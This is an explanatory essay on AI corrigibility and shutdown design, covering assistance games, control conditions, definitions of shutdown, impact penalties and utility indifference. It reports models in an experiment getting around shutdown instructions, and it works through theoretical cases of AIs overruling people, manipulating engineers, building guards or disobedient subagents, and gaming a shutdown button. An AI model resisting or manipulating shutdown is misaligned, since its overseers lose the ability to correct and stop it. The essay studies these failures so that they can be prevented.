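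One reply is that a well-informed AI should sometimes overrule people, as the car should overrule the toddler. If the AI's 95% confidence is justified, ignoring a person who errs 10% of the time is better for that person on average. But the AI's confidence may come from a mistaken model of people. In the earlier example of an operator who trusted a false display, an AI with the wrong model of human error concluded from one choice, at odds of about 350 to 1, that people don't care about the water. With the payoffs in the table, an AI that confident would defer only to someone who errs less than about once in 350 decisions.

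In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. They argue that making an AI uncertain about its utility function is not enough to make it corrigible. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, believing that if it does something alarming, they can simply tell it that they are dissatisfied. The AI would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

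The AI can treat the programmers' complaints as evidence about what satisfies people, but not as evidence that satisfaction was the wrong thing to maximise, because its goal is fixed as maximising satisfaction. The AI at the water plant would have the same fault if every candidate goal in its pool referred to the figures on the display. When the engineers received the laboratory's results and reached for the switch, the AI could explain their behaviour only as a mistake, and would then have a reason to trust them less.

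### When answers may be misleading

Even a small chance of a misleading answer can stop an AI from deferring. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adapts Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. There is a 90% chance she wants the hotel, in which case it is worth 45 on average. If her answer is always right, deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability e, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob books without asking once e is above about 1.2%.

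Rob tolerates so little error because Alice would lose only 5 points on average from a bad booking, but 45 from wrongly giving up a good one. In general, let G be the probability that a plan is good multiplied by the average gain if it is, and let L be the probability that it is bad multiplied by the average loss if it is. An AI that favours its plan defers if e is below L / (G + L). This threshold is 4/10 for the water plant at 60% confidence, 0.5/10 for the water plant at 95%, and 0.5/41 for the hotel.

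Alice's answer could mislead Rob because he mishears her or because she is lying, perhaps even to herself. Designers could try to build an AI that ignores these possibilities, but Neth replies that an AI needs an accurate model of human psychology for many tasks, such as playing the strategy game Diplomacy.

An AI can also want to hear an answer without being willing to follow it. Suppose Alice's answer is wrong 2% of the time, and Rob is free to decide after hearing it. If she says no, Rob still thinks there is a 16% chance that she wants the hotel. Booking is then worth about 2.8 and doing nothing is worth 0, so Rob books the hotel anyway.

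Some AIs will also prefer not to hear their judges' answer. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an agent worse off on average, provided that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Neth points out that agents which give extra weight to the worst outcomes sometimes refuse free information, because it might mislead them. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic AI should allow for errors in its own reasoning.

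Neth accepts that Rob may be acting rationally, given what it believes. But designers were meant to make an AI uncertain because they can't specify the right goal in advance. If the AI defers only when it starts with suitable beliefs about people, the designers have to specify those beliefs correctly instead, which is presumably just as hard. A single failure may also be enough to cause permanent harm. In another of Russell's examples, an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would turn the sky orange forever. If it is confident enough in the plan, it might go ahead without asking.

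### People who can't choose

How often a person seems to err depends on how the AI interprets their choices. Benavoli and colleagues study a version of the game in which the AI learns a person's utility function from their stated preferences. They prove that if the person is fully rational, the AI always remains under the person's supervision. If the person's rationality is limited, the AI can remain under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about the utility function. A standard neural network that predicts a single number for each option doesn't model this uncertainty.

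Benavoli and colleagues also prove that people look irrational when they choose between options they can't compare. For example, a resident might have no settled preference between softer water and cheaper water, and so give different answers on different days. If the AI assumes that the resident always has a preference, it will treat one of the answers as a mistake. Suppose a fifth of the AI's questions are like this and the resident answers them at random. The AI will estimate an error rate of about 10%, even if the resident answers all the other questions perfectly. If it were 95% confident in its plan, it would then stop deferring to the resident. The researchers conclude that the AI must allow for gaps in people's preferences.

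Developers of language models usually make people choose one of two answers, even when neither seems better. Those models do not reliably accept shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who warned models that they would be shut down when they started the next task. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got around the shutdown instruction to finish their work. This suggests that training on human judgements is not enough by itself to make an AI accept shutdown. It doesn't contradict the theorems, which are about agents that reason explicitly about what people want.

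### What control requires

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) formally define what an AI must do for a person to control whether it shuts down. In their model, the AI makes a decision, the person either requests shutdown or doesn't, and then the AI makes a second decision. Their main example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could use its first decision to manipulate the user into staying. If the user still asked it to stop, it could use its second to open a new chat window.

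They define three conditions:

- The AI is obedient if a request for shutdown is certain to shut down both the AI and any subagents it has created.
- The person is vigilant if, whenever continuing would be worse on average than shutting down, given what they can observe, they request shutdown.
- The AI is cautious if shutting it down would not leave people worse off than a neutral level, which counts as 0.

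An AI is shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the person is vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that such an AI has an expected value to the person of at least 0. If continuing would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant person requests shutdown and the AI obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. Because the AI is cautious, shutting down is worth at least 0 on average.

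Without caution, an AI could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the AI at the water plant removed the manual controls, so that shutting it down would leave the town without water, an outcome worth −20. Even a vigilant person would then leave it running in state C, because that state is worth −10.

The vigilance condition rules out deception that stops people from requesting a shutdown they need. But it concerns averages, so it allows some bad outcomes. If A and D look identical but D is rare, vigilant judges can let the AI continue and sometimes end up with contaminated water. An AI could also manipulate people if this came with large enough benefits, for example by curing cancer while persuading them to give it more computing power.

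Assistance games are meant to meet a different condition, which Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment. An AI meets it if it shuts down whenever continuing would be worse for the person, whether or not the person asks. If the AI is also cautious, its expected value is again at least 0. But the person may still not be in control. A shutdown-aligned chatbot could manipulate its user, work out what they really want, and then do the opposite of what they tell it. If the user changed their mind and simply wanted it to obey, the chatbot would leave them worse off than if it had shut down.

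Carey and Everitt use such changes of mind as a test of control. The AI passes if, after the change, its behaviour is still at least as good for the person as shutting down. They prove that an AI is obedient and ensures that the person is vigilant if and only if it passes for every change that does not make the person less vigilant.

They also show how an AI in an assistance game can fail this test. A person wants one of three options, and manipulation may change which one they ask for. An AI that knows how the request will change can manipulate the person, correct for the change, and do slightly better than it would by obeying. If it is wrong about the change, its expected result is −2/3, compared with 2/3 for an AI that leaves the person alone and does what they ask.

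Carey and Everitt therefore propose an algorithm that imposes the three conditions directly. The AI maximises its reward, but chooses only among policies that are certain to satisfy all three. If such a policy exists, the algorithm will find one.

Vigilance and caution are hard to check because they are defined by the person's true utility. To tell whether the judges at the water plant are vigilant, the AI has to know whether continuing is really worse than shutting down, which depends on V, not J. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who had this utility function could tell the AI to maximise it, and would have much less need for a switch.

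Obedience requires a definition of what counts as shut down, but it does not depend on the person's values. Carey and Everitt suggest ways to approximate the other two conditions, vigilance and caution. Debate between AI systems could help people stay vigilant, and methods that favour small or reversible effects could make an AI more cautious. However, their theorem requires vigilance with probability one, and they expect existing methods to fall short of this in some cases. They prove that if there is any chance of a lapse, the expected loss can be arbitrarily large, depending on the utility function.

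### When uncertainty is enough

Uncertainty about human values gives an AI a reason to accept shutdown when the person at the switch can judge its plan better than it can, even after it has used its other sources of information. The AI must also think the plan could be bad for the reason the person has in mind. An AI that has just started work at the water plant might meet these conditions, as long as the engineers test the water themselves. After years of studying the residents, it might no longer meet them, and it may also have found more ways to stop the engineers from switching it off.

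A mistake about human values can also cause both the AI's bad plan and its refusal to stop. If the AI wrongly believes that residents care only about the display, it may contaminate the water, and it will then dismiss the engineers' objection for the same reason. This is why Soares and colleagues want an AI that has no incentive to resist correction, even if its goal is wrong. Benavoli and colleagues propose that an instruction to shut down should take absolute priority over the AI's other tasks. The engineers could then switch the AI off without first convincing it that the water matters.

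## Can "shut down" be defined without judging the resulting state?

An AI can put an instruction to shut down ahead of its other tasks only if it has a rule for what counts as having shut down. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) argue that such a rule is much easier to find than a definition of human values. Nobody knows how to define human flourishing precisely, whereas an AI that has shut down stops acting, and they see nothing intrinsically dangerous in that.

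Soares and colleagues are less optimistic. Their analysis assumes that programmers already have a utility function that makes an AI shut down, but they call this assumption unrealistic because safe shutdown is hard to define. They accept that the case is easy if an AI runs on a single computer and has hardly affected the outside world, because it can save itself to disk and turn off the power. But if the AI has begun to construct a building, it may endanger people nearby if it stops controlling the heavy machinery at once. If it first takes down what it has built, parts of the AI must keep running for hours or days.

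The water plant has a similar problem. Suppose the AI disinfects the water by running a dosing pump for five minutes every hour. The engineers switch the AI off two minutes into a dose, and the pump keeps running. The water receives 12 times the usual amount of disinfectant, while the display, which the AI also controlled, still shows the last good figures. The AI is off, but the plant has gone from state A to something like state D, with a true value of −10.

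A good definition should also handle two other cases. In one, the AI has started a subagent, such as a copy of its control program on a rented server, and the subagent keeps contaminating the water after the AI stops. In the other, the AI builds a machine to keep itself switched off forever. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* describes an extreme version, in which a subagent takes over all the matter in the universe to make sure nothing ever reactivates the AI by accident.

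### A test of the AI's last action

The simplest definition in Soares and colleagues' paper is a shutdown predicate. In their model, the AI takes an action a₁, observes whether someone has pressed the shutdown button, and then takes a second action a₂. The programmers decide which final actions count as shutting down. The predicate Sh(a₂) is true for those actions and false for all others. If someone has pressed the button, the shutdown utility function is

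U_S(a₁, pressed, a₂) = c_high if Sh(a₂) is true, and c_low otherwise

where c_high is greater than c_low. (The exact size of c_high affects whether the AI wants people to press the button, which is a separate problem.)

This formula doesn't refer to human values. It also gives the AI no reason to build a guard, because the final action counts as a shutdown whatever happens afterwards. But the formula fails in the other two cases for the same reason. "Save to disk and cut the power" satisfies the predicate whether the dosing pump is open or closed, and whether or not a copy is running on a rented server.

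To deal with subagents, Soares and colleagues let the shutdown utility function depend more substantially on a₁, so that it can give a low value to an AI that has built a successor nobody can shut down. The engineers at the plant might go further and require that when the AI stops, everything it has started stops too. That rule would stop the copy on the rented server, but also a pressure regulator that the AI had installed to keep the pipes from bursting and the small program that closes the dosing pump after five minutes.

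The subagent and the halted plant therefore call for opposite rules, since something the AI started has to stop in the first case and something has to carry on in the second. The engineers could list in advance which programs should stop and which should continue, but they would have to know what harm would result from stopping or continuing each one. The list would also omit anything the AI had started without their knowledge.

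Making the rule stricter doesn't help either. If the programmers told the AI to make its creations obey shutdown commands "at all costs", it might spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down if asked.

### A fact about the hardware

Goldstein and Robinson suggest defining shutdown by computing power. If c(t) is the amount of computing power the AI is using at time t, the AI is shut down at t when

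c(t) < θ

for some low threshold θ. People can check a condition like this without the AI's help. If the AI runs on three servers, for example, the engineers could require each one to draw less than 5 watts and measure it with a meter.

It is harder to define what counts as the AI. Counting only the three servers leaves out the copy on the rented server, and counting copies requires a definition of a copy. Goldstein and Robinson warn that an AI might adopt dangerous views about its identity. It might think that it dies whenever it splits in two, or even whenever it changes. If it thought it was identical with all its copies and similar versions, it might try to destroy the world to make sure all of them were off.

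The definition must also specify how long the AI should stay off. If shutdown is temporary, an AI with another goal to return to may first set up defences so that nobody can permanently disable it while it is off. If shutdown is permanent, the AI may have a reason to stop people from restarting it. Suppose its utility is 1 if it never runs again and 0 otherwise. If it switches itself off immediately, the chance that it never runs again is 99.9%. If it first builds a machine that locks the engineers out of the server room, the chance is 99.99%. An AI that maximises expected utility will build the machine because doing so raises its expected utility by 0.0009.

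Goldstein and Robinson think this kind of behaviour is unlikely. An AI that is off can't take further precautions, so it would have to take them beforehand, and people might notice and get in its way. Simply trying to shut down would be more reliable. This reply is good if people can still obstruct the AI, but weaker if the AI could finish the machine before anyone noticed. They also argue that an AI can't wrongly believe it has shut down, since anything that thinks must exist. But the guard protects against a later restart, which an AI can be unsure about while it is still running.

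A reader of Arbital's page proposed a utility function that is satisfied once the chance of the AI running a particular power-off routine exceeds 99.999%. Further precautions would then gain the AI nothing. But the reader pointed out that the AI might be able to get around this by copying itself.

### Doing nothing, and coming to an end

Researchers who study simulated agents often include doing nothing among the available actions. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, assume a null action that has the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step. Shutdown at time T could then mean an unbroken run of null actions:

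a_t = null for every t ≥ T

In a simulation, the programmer decides what the null action does. At a real plant, "do nothing" could mean several things.

| What the AI's controller does | What the dosing pump does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sends no further commands | Stays open | 12 times the usual dose |
| Sends a signal of zero | Stays closed | No disinfectant |
| Repeats the usual schedule | Opens for five minutes an hour | The usual dose |

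Each row describes a fact about signals, but only the last keeps the water properly disinfected, and it also looks least like a shut-down AI. The engineers can't choose among the three without considering what will happen to the water.

A series of null actions doesn't stop a subagent that is already running. Because the definition covers all later times, it could also give the AI a reason to build the guard if the AI expected someone to restart it with a different goal.

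Shutdown can also be defined in terms of the AI's trajectory, the sequence of states and actions it goes through. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) represents shutdown as a terminal state, s_off, after which the agent takes no more actions and receives no more rewards. An AI's preferences about the length of its trajectory could then be defined in terms of shutdown, without describing anything else in the world.

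This definition gives the AI no reason to build a guard, because nothing after the end of the trajectory counts. It therefore also makes no difference whether the AI closes the pump or leaves it open, or whether it stops a subagent or lets it run. This doesn't matter in a simulation, where the world usually ends with the trajectory, but at the plant people go on drinking the water after the AI's trajectory ends.

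Even in simulations, results can depend on how researchers represent shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues found that some methods for limiting side effects led an agent to disable its off switch in an environment where shutdown ended the simulation, but not in one where shutdown left the agent stuck in place.

### Why indifference is not enough

These definitions treat many different ways of shutting down as equally good. Arbital illustrates the problem with a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. This function doesn't favour switching off over any other action, so it leaves the AI's behaviour undefined rather than making the AI do nothing. In practice, the AI's internal systems might keep running anyway, and the resulting behaviour could be both coherent and harmful.

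The same applies to the shutdown predicate. "Close the pump, then cut the power" and "open the pump, then cut the power" both score c_high, so something other than the utility function will determine which one the AI does. A shutdown utility function has to distinguish harmless behaviour from harmful behaviour, which it can't do if it gives both the same score.

Arbital therefore sets two requirements. First, the utility function must make a generally intelligent agent switch itself off and do nothing else, even though the same agent would make paperclips if it had a utility function for paperclips. This rules out trivial solutions such as a rock, which is harmless but isn't an AI. Second, the function should be "omni-safe", meaning that the AI would shut down safely even if it could bring about any other outcome in a single step.

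Suppose the AI at the plant had a button for every possible outcome. One button switches it off with a 99.9% chance that it stays off. Another turns the town into a fortress around the server room, which raises the chance to 99.99999%. An AI that maximises its chance of staying off will press the second button. The real AI has no such button, so the same utility function might pass every test the engineers run.

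Omni-safety is a very high standard, and a program that controls only pumps and filters may not need a definition of shutdown that meets it. But if the definition doesn't meet it, the designers are relying on their estimate of what the AI can't do, and that estimate may become wrong as the AI becomes more capable.

### Changing as little as possible

Arbital treats safe shutdown as a special case of low impact, the problem of having an AI carry out a task while changing the rest of the world as little as possible. The AI could then choose among the ways to be off without a list of harms, by picking the one that changes the world least.

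Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the AI the utility function

U = u − μR

where u is its ordinary goal, R is a penalty for its impact on the world, and μ determines how much the penalty matters. They put an upper limit on u but not on R, so that no amount of success can make up for an enormous impact. For shutdown, u could be 1 if the AI stays off and 0 otherwise.

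The penalty compares the world with one in which the AI was never turned on. To make that a real possibility, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sending the start signal along a wire that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting the signal. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't.

An AI can't avoid moving some atoms, so the comparison has to ignore most details. The designers choose millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V_w is the list of values these quantities take in world w, one version of the penalty is

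R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

This is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any such list.

Suppose the only item on the list is whether the county's electricity use is normal. The chance that it is normal is 95% if the AI was never turned on or if it quietly switches itself off, and 5% if it builds a large machine to guard its off state. With μ set to 10, switching off quietly is worth 0.999 − 0 = 0.999, while building the guard is worth 0.9999 − 10 × 0.9, or about −8. The AI therefore switches off quietly, although nobody told it that guards were bad. The penalty would also discourage it from leaving a subagent behind, provided that the subagent would affect the quantities on the list.

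One common worry about low impact matters less for shutdown. Designers might start with a very large μ, at which the AI does nothing, and reduce it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. An AI that is shutting down doesn't need to do anything useful, so μ can stay high.

More importantly for this question, they also concede that we cannot successfully define negative impacts ahead of time. So although they want an AI with low negative impact, their penalty applies to changes of every kind.

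### Measuring impact by what remains possible

Later researchers tried to measure impact in a way that gives more weight to serious changes. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which measures how many states the AI has made harder or impossible to reach. Let R(x; s) be how easily the AI can reach state s from state x, on a scale from 0 to 1. If s_t is the current state and s′_t is the state used for comparison, the penalty is

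d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/N) × Σ over s of max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

where N is the number of states. The formula averages the losses and ignores any gains. It gives a larger penalty for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one, because more states become unreachable.

Suppose all four states of the water plant are reachable at first. If an overdose of disinfectant corrodes the pipes so badly that A and B become unreachable, the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If the AI instead installs a safety device that makes C and D unreachable, the penalty is also 0.5. The formula treats the loss of clean water and the loss of contaminated water as equally serious. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people care much more about being able to reach some states than others, and suggest giving each state a weight. People could supply the weights through feedback, which would make value learning part of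 the impact measure.

Turner and colleagues propose a method called attainable utility preservation. The designers give the AI a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its main one. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, null)|

where Q_i(s, a) is how well the AI could expect to do at auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal. The AI subtracts a scaled version of this penalty from its ordinary reward. Unlike relative reachability, the formula counts gains as well as losses. One reason is that an AI which avoids being switched off gains ability compared with an AI that is off, and Turner and colleagues want to penalise that too.

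Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, so the goals contained no information about what people wanted. In small grid worlds, agents with this penalty still completed their tasks while avoiding side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner, and in one case five random goals were enough. Turner and colleagues think this works because different goals often depend on the same things. For example, a factory robot that breaks an expensive machine makes many goals harder to achieve.

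This is good evidence that an AI can avoid some kinds of damage without a description of harm, but the grid worlds were tiny and allowed only five actions. If the plant's engineers drew random goals from its pressures and flow rates, perhaps none of those goals would depend on whether the residents were ill.

The method also has a weakness with subagents, because it measures what the AI itself could achieve. If the AI can build a subagent without changing its own abilities, it can then take null actions forever and receive no further penalty, whatever the subagent does.

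### How the baseline brings values back

Every low-impact measure needs a baseline, the state or course of events with which the AI compares its effects. Researchers have mainly considered three.

The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the AI began. An AI with this baseline may try to prevent changes that have nothing to do with its own actions. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry person couldn't eat it, because nothing could bring the sushi back once it was eaten.

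The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the AI had never acted. Using it removes the reason to interfere with the sushi but creates another problem, called offsetting. In another simulation, the agent received a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it could fall and break. The agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

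The stepwise inaction baseline is what would happen if the AI did nothing instead of its latest action. Turner and colleagues introduced it to prevent offsetting. Once the vase is safe on the floor, doing nothing leaves it there, so the AI has no reason to put it back.

Suppose the AI took over a plant that was producing contaminated water and improved the plant until it reached state A. The engineers now tell the AI to shut down while the dosing pump is open and a subagent is running. The table shows what each baseline would encourage the AI to do.

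| Baseline | What the AI compares its effects with | What it has a reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The contaminated plant it took over | Contaminate the water again |
| Inaction | The plant as it would be now without the AI | Contaminate the water again, unless the engineers would have fixed it by now |
| Stepwise inaction | The plant if the AI does nothing from now on | Leave the pump open and the subagent running |

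If the plant had started out clean, the first two baselines would have encouraged the AI to close the pump. So whether they give a good result depends on whether the state used for comparison was good, and someone has to judge that.

The stepwise baseline fails even when the plant was clean. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to maximise the disinfectant in the tank. After an hour, the AI can still have 90 litres if it closes the pump and then does nothing, but only 20 if it does nothing at all. Attainable utility preservation therefore gives closing the pump a penalty of 70 and leaving it open a penalty of 0. Relative reachability ignores gains, so it might not penalise closing the pump, but it wouldn't penalise leaving it open either.

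The same fault appears whenever a system needs continuous control. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI driving a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the AI did nothing, so the AI receives no penalty for spilling coffee in it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) says that a baseline should represent a safe policy, and that inaction is often unsafe in tasks like driving. Experts could design a safe policy for each task, but this takes time and isn't always possible. Lindner and colleagues regard the general problem as open.

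They also point out that people sometimes want offsetting. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, or the wind may knock over a vase inside. Closing the dosing pump is like closing the door, and contaminating the water again is like putting the vase back on the belt. The AI should reverse what it did as a means to its task, but not the result that the task was for. To tell these apart, it needs to know why people gave it the task, and none of the three baselines contains that information.

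The AI also has to look far enough ahead. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that receives 1 point for every step it stays on, and shuts down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. If each point counts for 0.4% less than the one before, staying on forever is worth 250 points. If the agent does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next and collect 249. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately is therefore only 1 point, even though disabling it determines whether the agent stays on or shuts down. To correct this, they suggest comparing longer periods of inaction. At the plant, an AI that looked only a second ahead would find that hardly any extra disinfectant had reached the water.

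Another possible baseline is the plant under human control. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy to use as a reference value the expected performance of an agent that always hands its decisions to a person. If the AI compared its shutdown with what the engineers would do at the manual controls, it would have a reason to close the pump and no reason to contaminate the water again. But this baseline depends on the engineers' judgement, including their mistakes, and it works only if they still know how to run the plant.

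Even a good baseline doesn't show which departures from it are bad. Lindner and colleagues argue that existing measures still need some notion of value, because side effects can be harmful, neutral or beneficial. An AI that moves around may change the weather slightly, which normally doesn't matter but would if the change led to a hurricane. A penalty large enough to prevent every unpredictable change may leave the AI unable to act at all, while a smaller one may let it cause real damage.

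### Stopping and cleaning up

Arbital distinguishes shutting down from safely aborting. An abort utility function would make the AI abandon all its earlier plans and actions in a low-impact way, then save itself to disk with its log files intact. This would be more useful than a plain shutdown but harder to define, so Arbital recommends working on shutdown first.

At the plant, a plain shutdown might take a second, but to abort safely, the AI would have to close the dosing pump, flush out the overdosed water, stop its subagents and return the valves to manual control. If this took 40 minutes, the AI that the engineers wanted to stop would control the plant for all of that time. They might have pressed the switch because they had discovered that the display was false, yet they would be relying on the same AI to clean up and to report when it had finished.

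Requiring the AI to clean up also gives it a new goal, which it could achieve in a bad way. Soares and colleagues warn that this could happen with any shutdown policy that requires an AI to dispose of dangerous materials. If the AI at the plant had to get rid of the disinfectant before switching off, the quickest method might be to empty the tank into a river.

Some measures of low impact could conflict with a safe abort. Armstrong and Levinstein consider measuring impact by whether a later observer could tell that the AI had ever been turned on. They compare this to someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no trace, and so presumably had very little impact. An AI that tried to be undetectable would have a reason to delete its log files, which the engineers would need to find out what went wrong.

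The engineers could avoid relying on the AI by changing the equipment, for example by fitting the dosing pump with a spring that closes it whenever the control signal stops. The halted plant would then no longer overdose the water, but it would send it out with no disinfectant. They could have the main pumps stop as well, but then the hospital and the fire hydrants might run dry. No setting is harmless, so someone has to decide which harm would be least serious and how long the town could put up with it.

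### What can be stated as a fact

The engineers can define a bare shutdown of known machines without judging what is good for the town. They can require that the three servers draw less than 5 watts, that the network cables are unplugged and that no commands reach the pumps. An engineer could check this in a few minutes, and someone who didn't care about the water would get the same answer.

Whether a copy of the AI is running elsewhere is also a question of fact, once someone has decided what counts as a copy. But nobody can inspect every computer, so the engineers may have to rely on records of what the AI sent out before they switched it off.

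To define shutting down "safely", engineers need a view of harm that lets them decide which of the AI's creations should keep running, where the pumps and valves should come to rest, and how much effort the AI may spend on staying off. Some of these decisions are less visible with a low-impact measure, because people make them when they choose its baseline and list of quantities.

This view of harm can be much less complete than the one value learning needs. In another proposal, Armstrong and Levinstein take a large set of possible utility functions and require that turning the AI on should make little expected difference to any of them. The set should be broad enough to include whatever people may care about, but nobody has to find out which function is correct. At the plant, the change from A to D loses 20 points if people care about the water and gains 1 point if they care about the display.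 An AI that had to keep both differences small would avoid the change without knowing whether people cared about the water or the display.

The engineers need even less if they only want to switch off one plant. They could agree on a maximum dose of disinfectant and a minimum water pressure, and choose equipment that stays within those limits for the hour it takes someone to reach the manual controls. They would still have to judge which states of the plant are acceptable, but only for a few measurable quantities over a short time, and they could do it before turning on the AI.

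## Which designs make an AI accept shutdown without rating outcomes by human approval?

Suppose the engineers at the water plant have agreed on what counts as shutting down and installed a button that tells the AI to do it. They still need an AI that will let them press it. An AI that defers to people because it is unsure what they want may stop deferring once it has studied them for long enough. Researchers have therefore looked for designs that would make an AI accept shutdown even if it is certain of a wrong goal. One design makes the AI indifferent to the button, another makes it indifferent to how long it runs, and a third makes shutdown its goal.

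### What a shutdown button requires

Soares and colleagues start with two utility functions. The normal one, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt at describing what they want, and it may be wrong. The other, U_S, makes the AI shut down. The problem is to combine them into a single function U that meets five requirements:

1. If someone presses the button, the AI has a reason to shut down.
2. The AI has no reason to prevent people from pressing the button.
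3. The AI has no reason to press the button itself or to make other people press it.
4. The AI has a reason to build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the AI maximises U_N.

The obvious way to combine the functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Whether this works depends on c, the amount of utility the AI gets for shutting down.

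Suppose running the plant normally is worth 10 by U_N, and there is a 50% chance that the engineers will press the button. The AI could also spend some of its effort reassuring or alarming the engineers, either of which would reduce the value of its work to 9.

| Action | Value if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the plant normally | 10 | 0.5 | 5 + 0.5c |
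| Reassure the engineers | 9 | 0.1 | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Alarm the engineers | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9c |

If c is below 7.75, the AI does best by reassuring the engineers so that they don't press the button. If c is above 10.25, it does best by alarming them so that they press it. It runs the plant normally only if c is between these two values.

Soares and colleagues prove that both problems are general. Their first theorem shows that if an action scores lower on U_N than the AI's normal action but makes a press less likely, the AI will prefer it when c is low enough. Their second theorem shows the same for actions that make a press more likely, when c is high enough.

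The safe range for c shrinks as the AI loses fewer points by manipulating the engineers. If reassuring or alarming them lost the AI only 0.1 points, c would have to lie between 9.775 and 10.025. If it lost the AI nothing, c would have to be exactly 10, the number of points the AI can get when nobody presses the button.

The programmers could set c to 10, but the right number changes as the AI works. If the AI discovers a way of running the plant worth 20, and manipulation still costs 1 point, it will prevent a press unless c is at least 17.75. If a burst main instead reduces the best available result to 5, the AI will try to get the engineers to press the button whenever c is above 5.25.

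Another approach is to add penalties for deceiving the engineers or blocking the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues reject this because the AI would still benefit from influencing the engineers, so it would have a reason to look for methods the penalties don't cover. They compare it to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread, to compete with the heating coil. They want an AI that never has an incentive to influence the engineers.

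### Compensating the AI for a press

Stuart Armstrong proposed a method called utility indifference, which adjusts the payment for shutdown to match whatever the AI could otherwise have achieved. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the AI takes an action a₁, learns whether someone has pressed the button, and then takes a final action. Its utility is

U = U_N if nobody has pressed the button, and U_S + f(a₁) if somebody has

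where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

E stands for expected value. The first term of f gives the AI the value it would have expected without a press, and the second cancels the value it expects from shutting down.

Suppose shutting down has a value of 3 under U_S. If the AI runs the plant normally, f is 10 − 3 = 7, so its expected utility is 10 whether or not the engineers press the button. If it reassures or alarms them, f is 9 − 3 = 6, and its expected utility is 9 in either case. It therefore runs the plant normally, because it gains nothing by changing the chance of a press. If the engineers do press the button, the AI shuts down, since f is already fixed and the AI's final action affects only U_S.

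This works for any U_N. An AI that cared only about perfect figures on the display would be just as indifferent to the button, so nobody has to rate states of the town to make it accept shutdown. People still have to supply U_S, so they still have to define what counts as shutting down safely.

However, the method fails the fourth requirement. Suppose the AI is writing new control software for the pumps. Making the software obey the shutdown button would lower the U_N score from 10 to 9.99. If the software doesn't obey, the pumps will keep running after a press, which U_S rates at −1,000. With the obedient software, the AI expects 9.99 whether or not the button is pressed. With the disobedient software, f rises to 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so the AI expects 10 either way. It therefore writes the disobedient software. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so however small the gain in U_N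 and however bad the result by U_S.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* points out that an AI with this kind of adjustment will not keep its shutdown function if it can modify itself. Removing the function would be disastrous if someone pressed the button, but the adjustment would offset the low utility of that outcome, so the AI would have no reason to keep the function.

The method can also give the AI a reason to get itself shut down. Before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, the AI acts as if it were certain that nobody will. Soares and colleagues give the example of an AI that gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Because the AI assumes the button will stay unpressed, it would then expect heads and 10 points, so it builds the arm.

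Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. An AI doing this could take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down unless they paid off. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive whenever things went worse than it expected, so that people would press the button for it. It might also try to change the engineers' habits if they tended to press the button when things were going well as measured by U_N.

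Arbital describes several attempts to repair the method. In one, the AI treats the chance of a press as fixed at, say, 25%, and maximises

0.75 × E[U_N | no press] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press]

Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The AI could commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. It would then act as if it had reduced the chance of a collision to 25%. It could also buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

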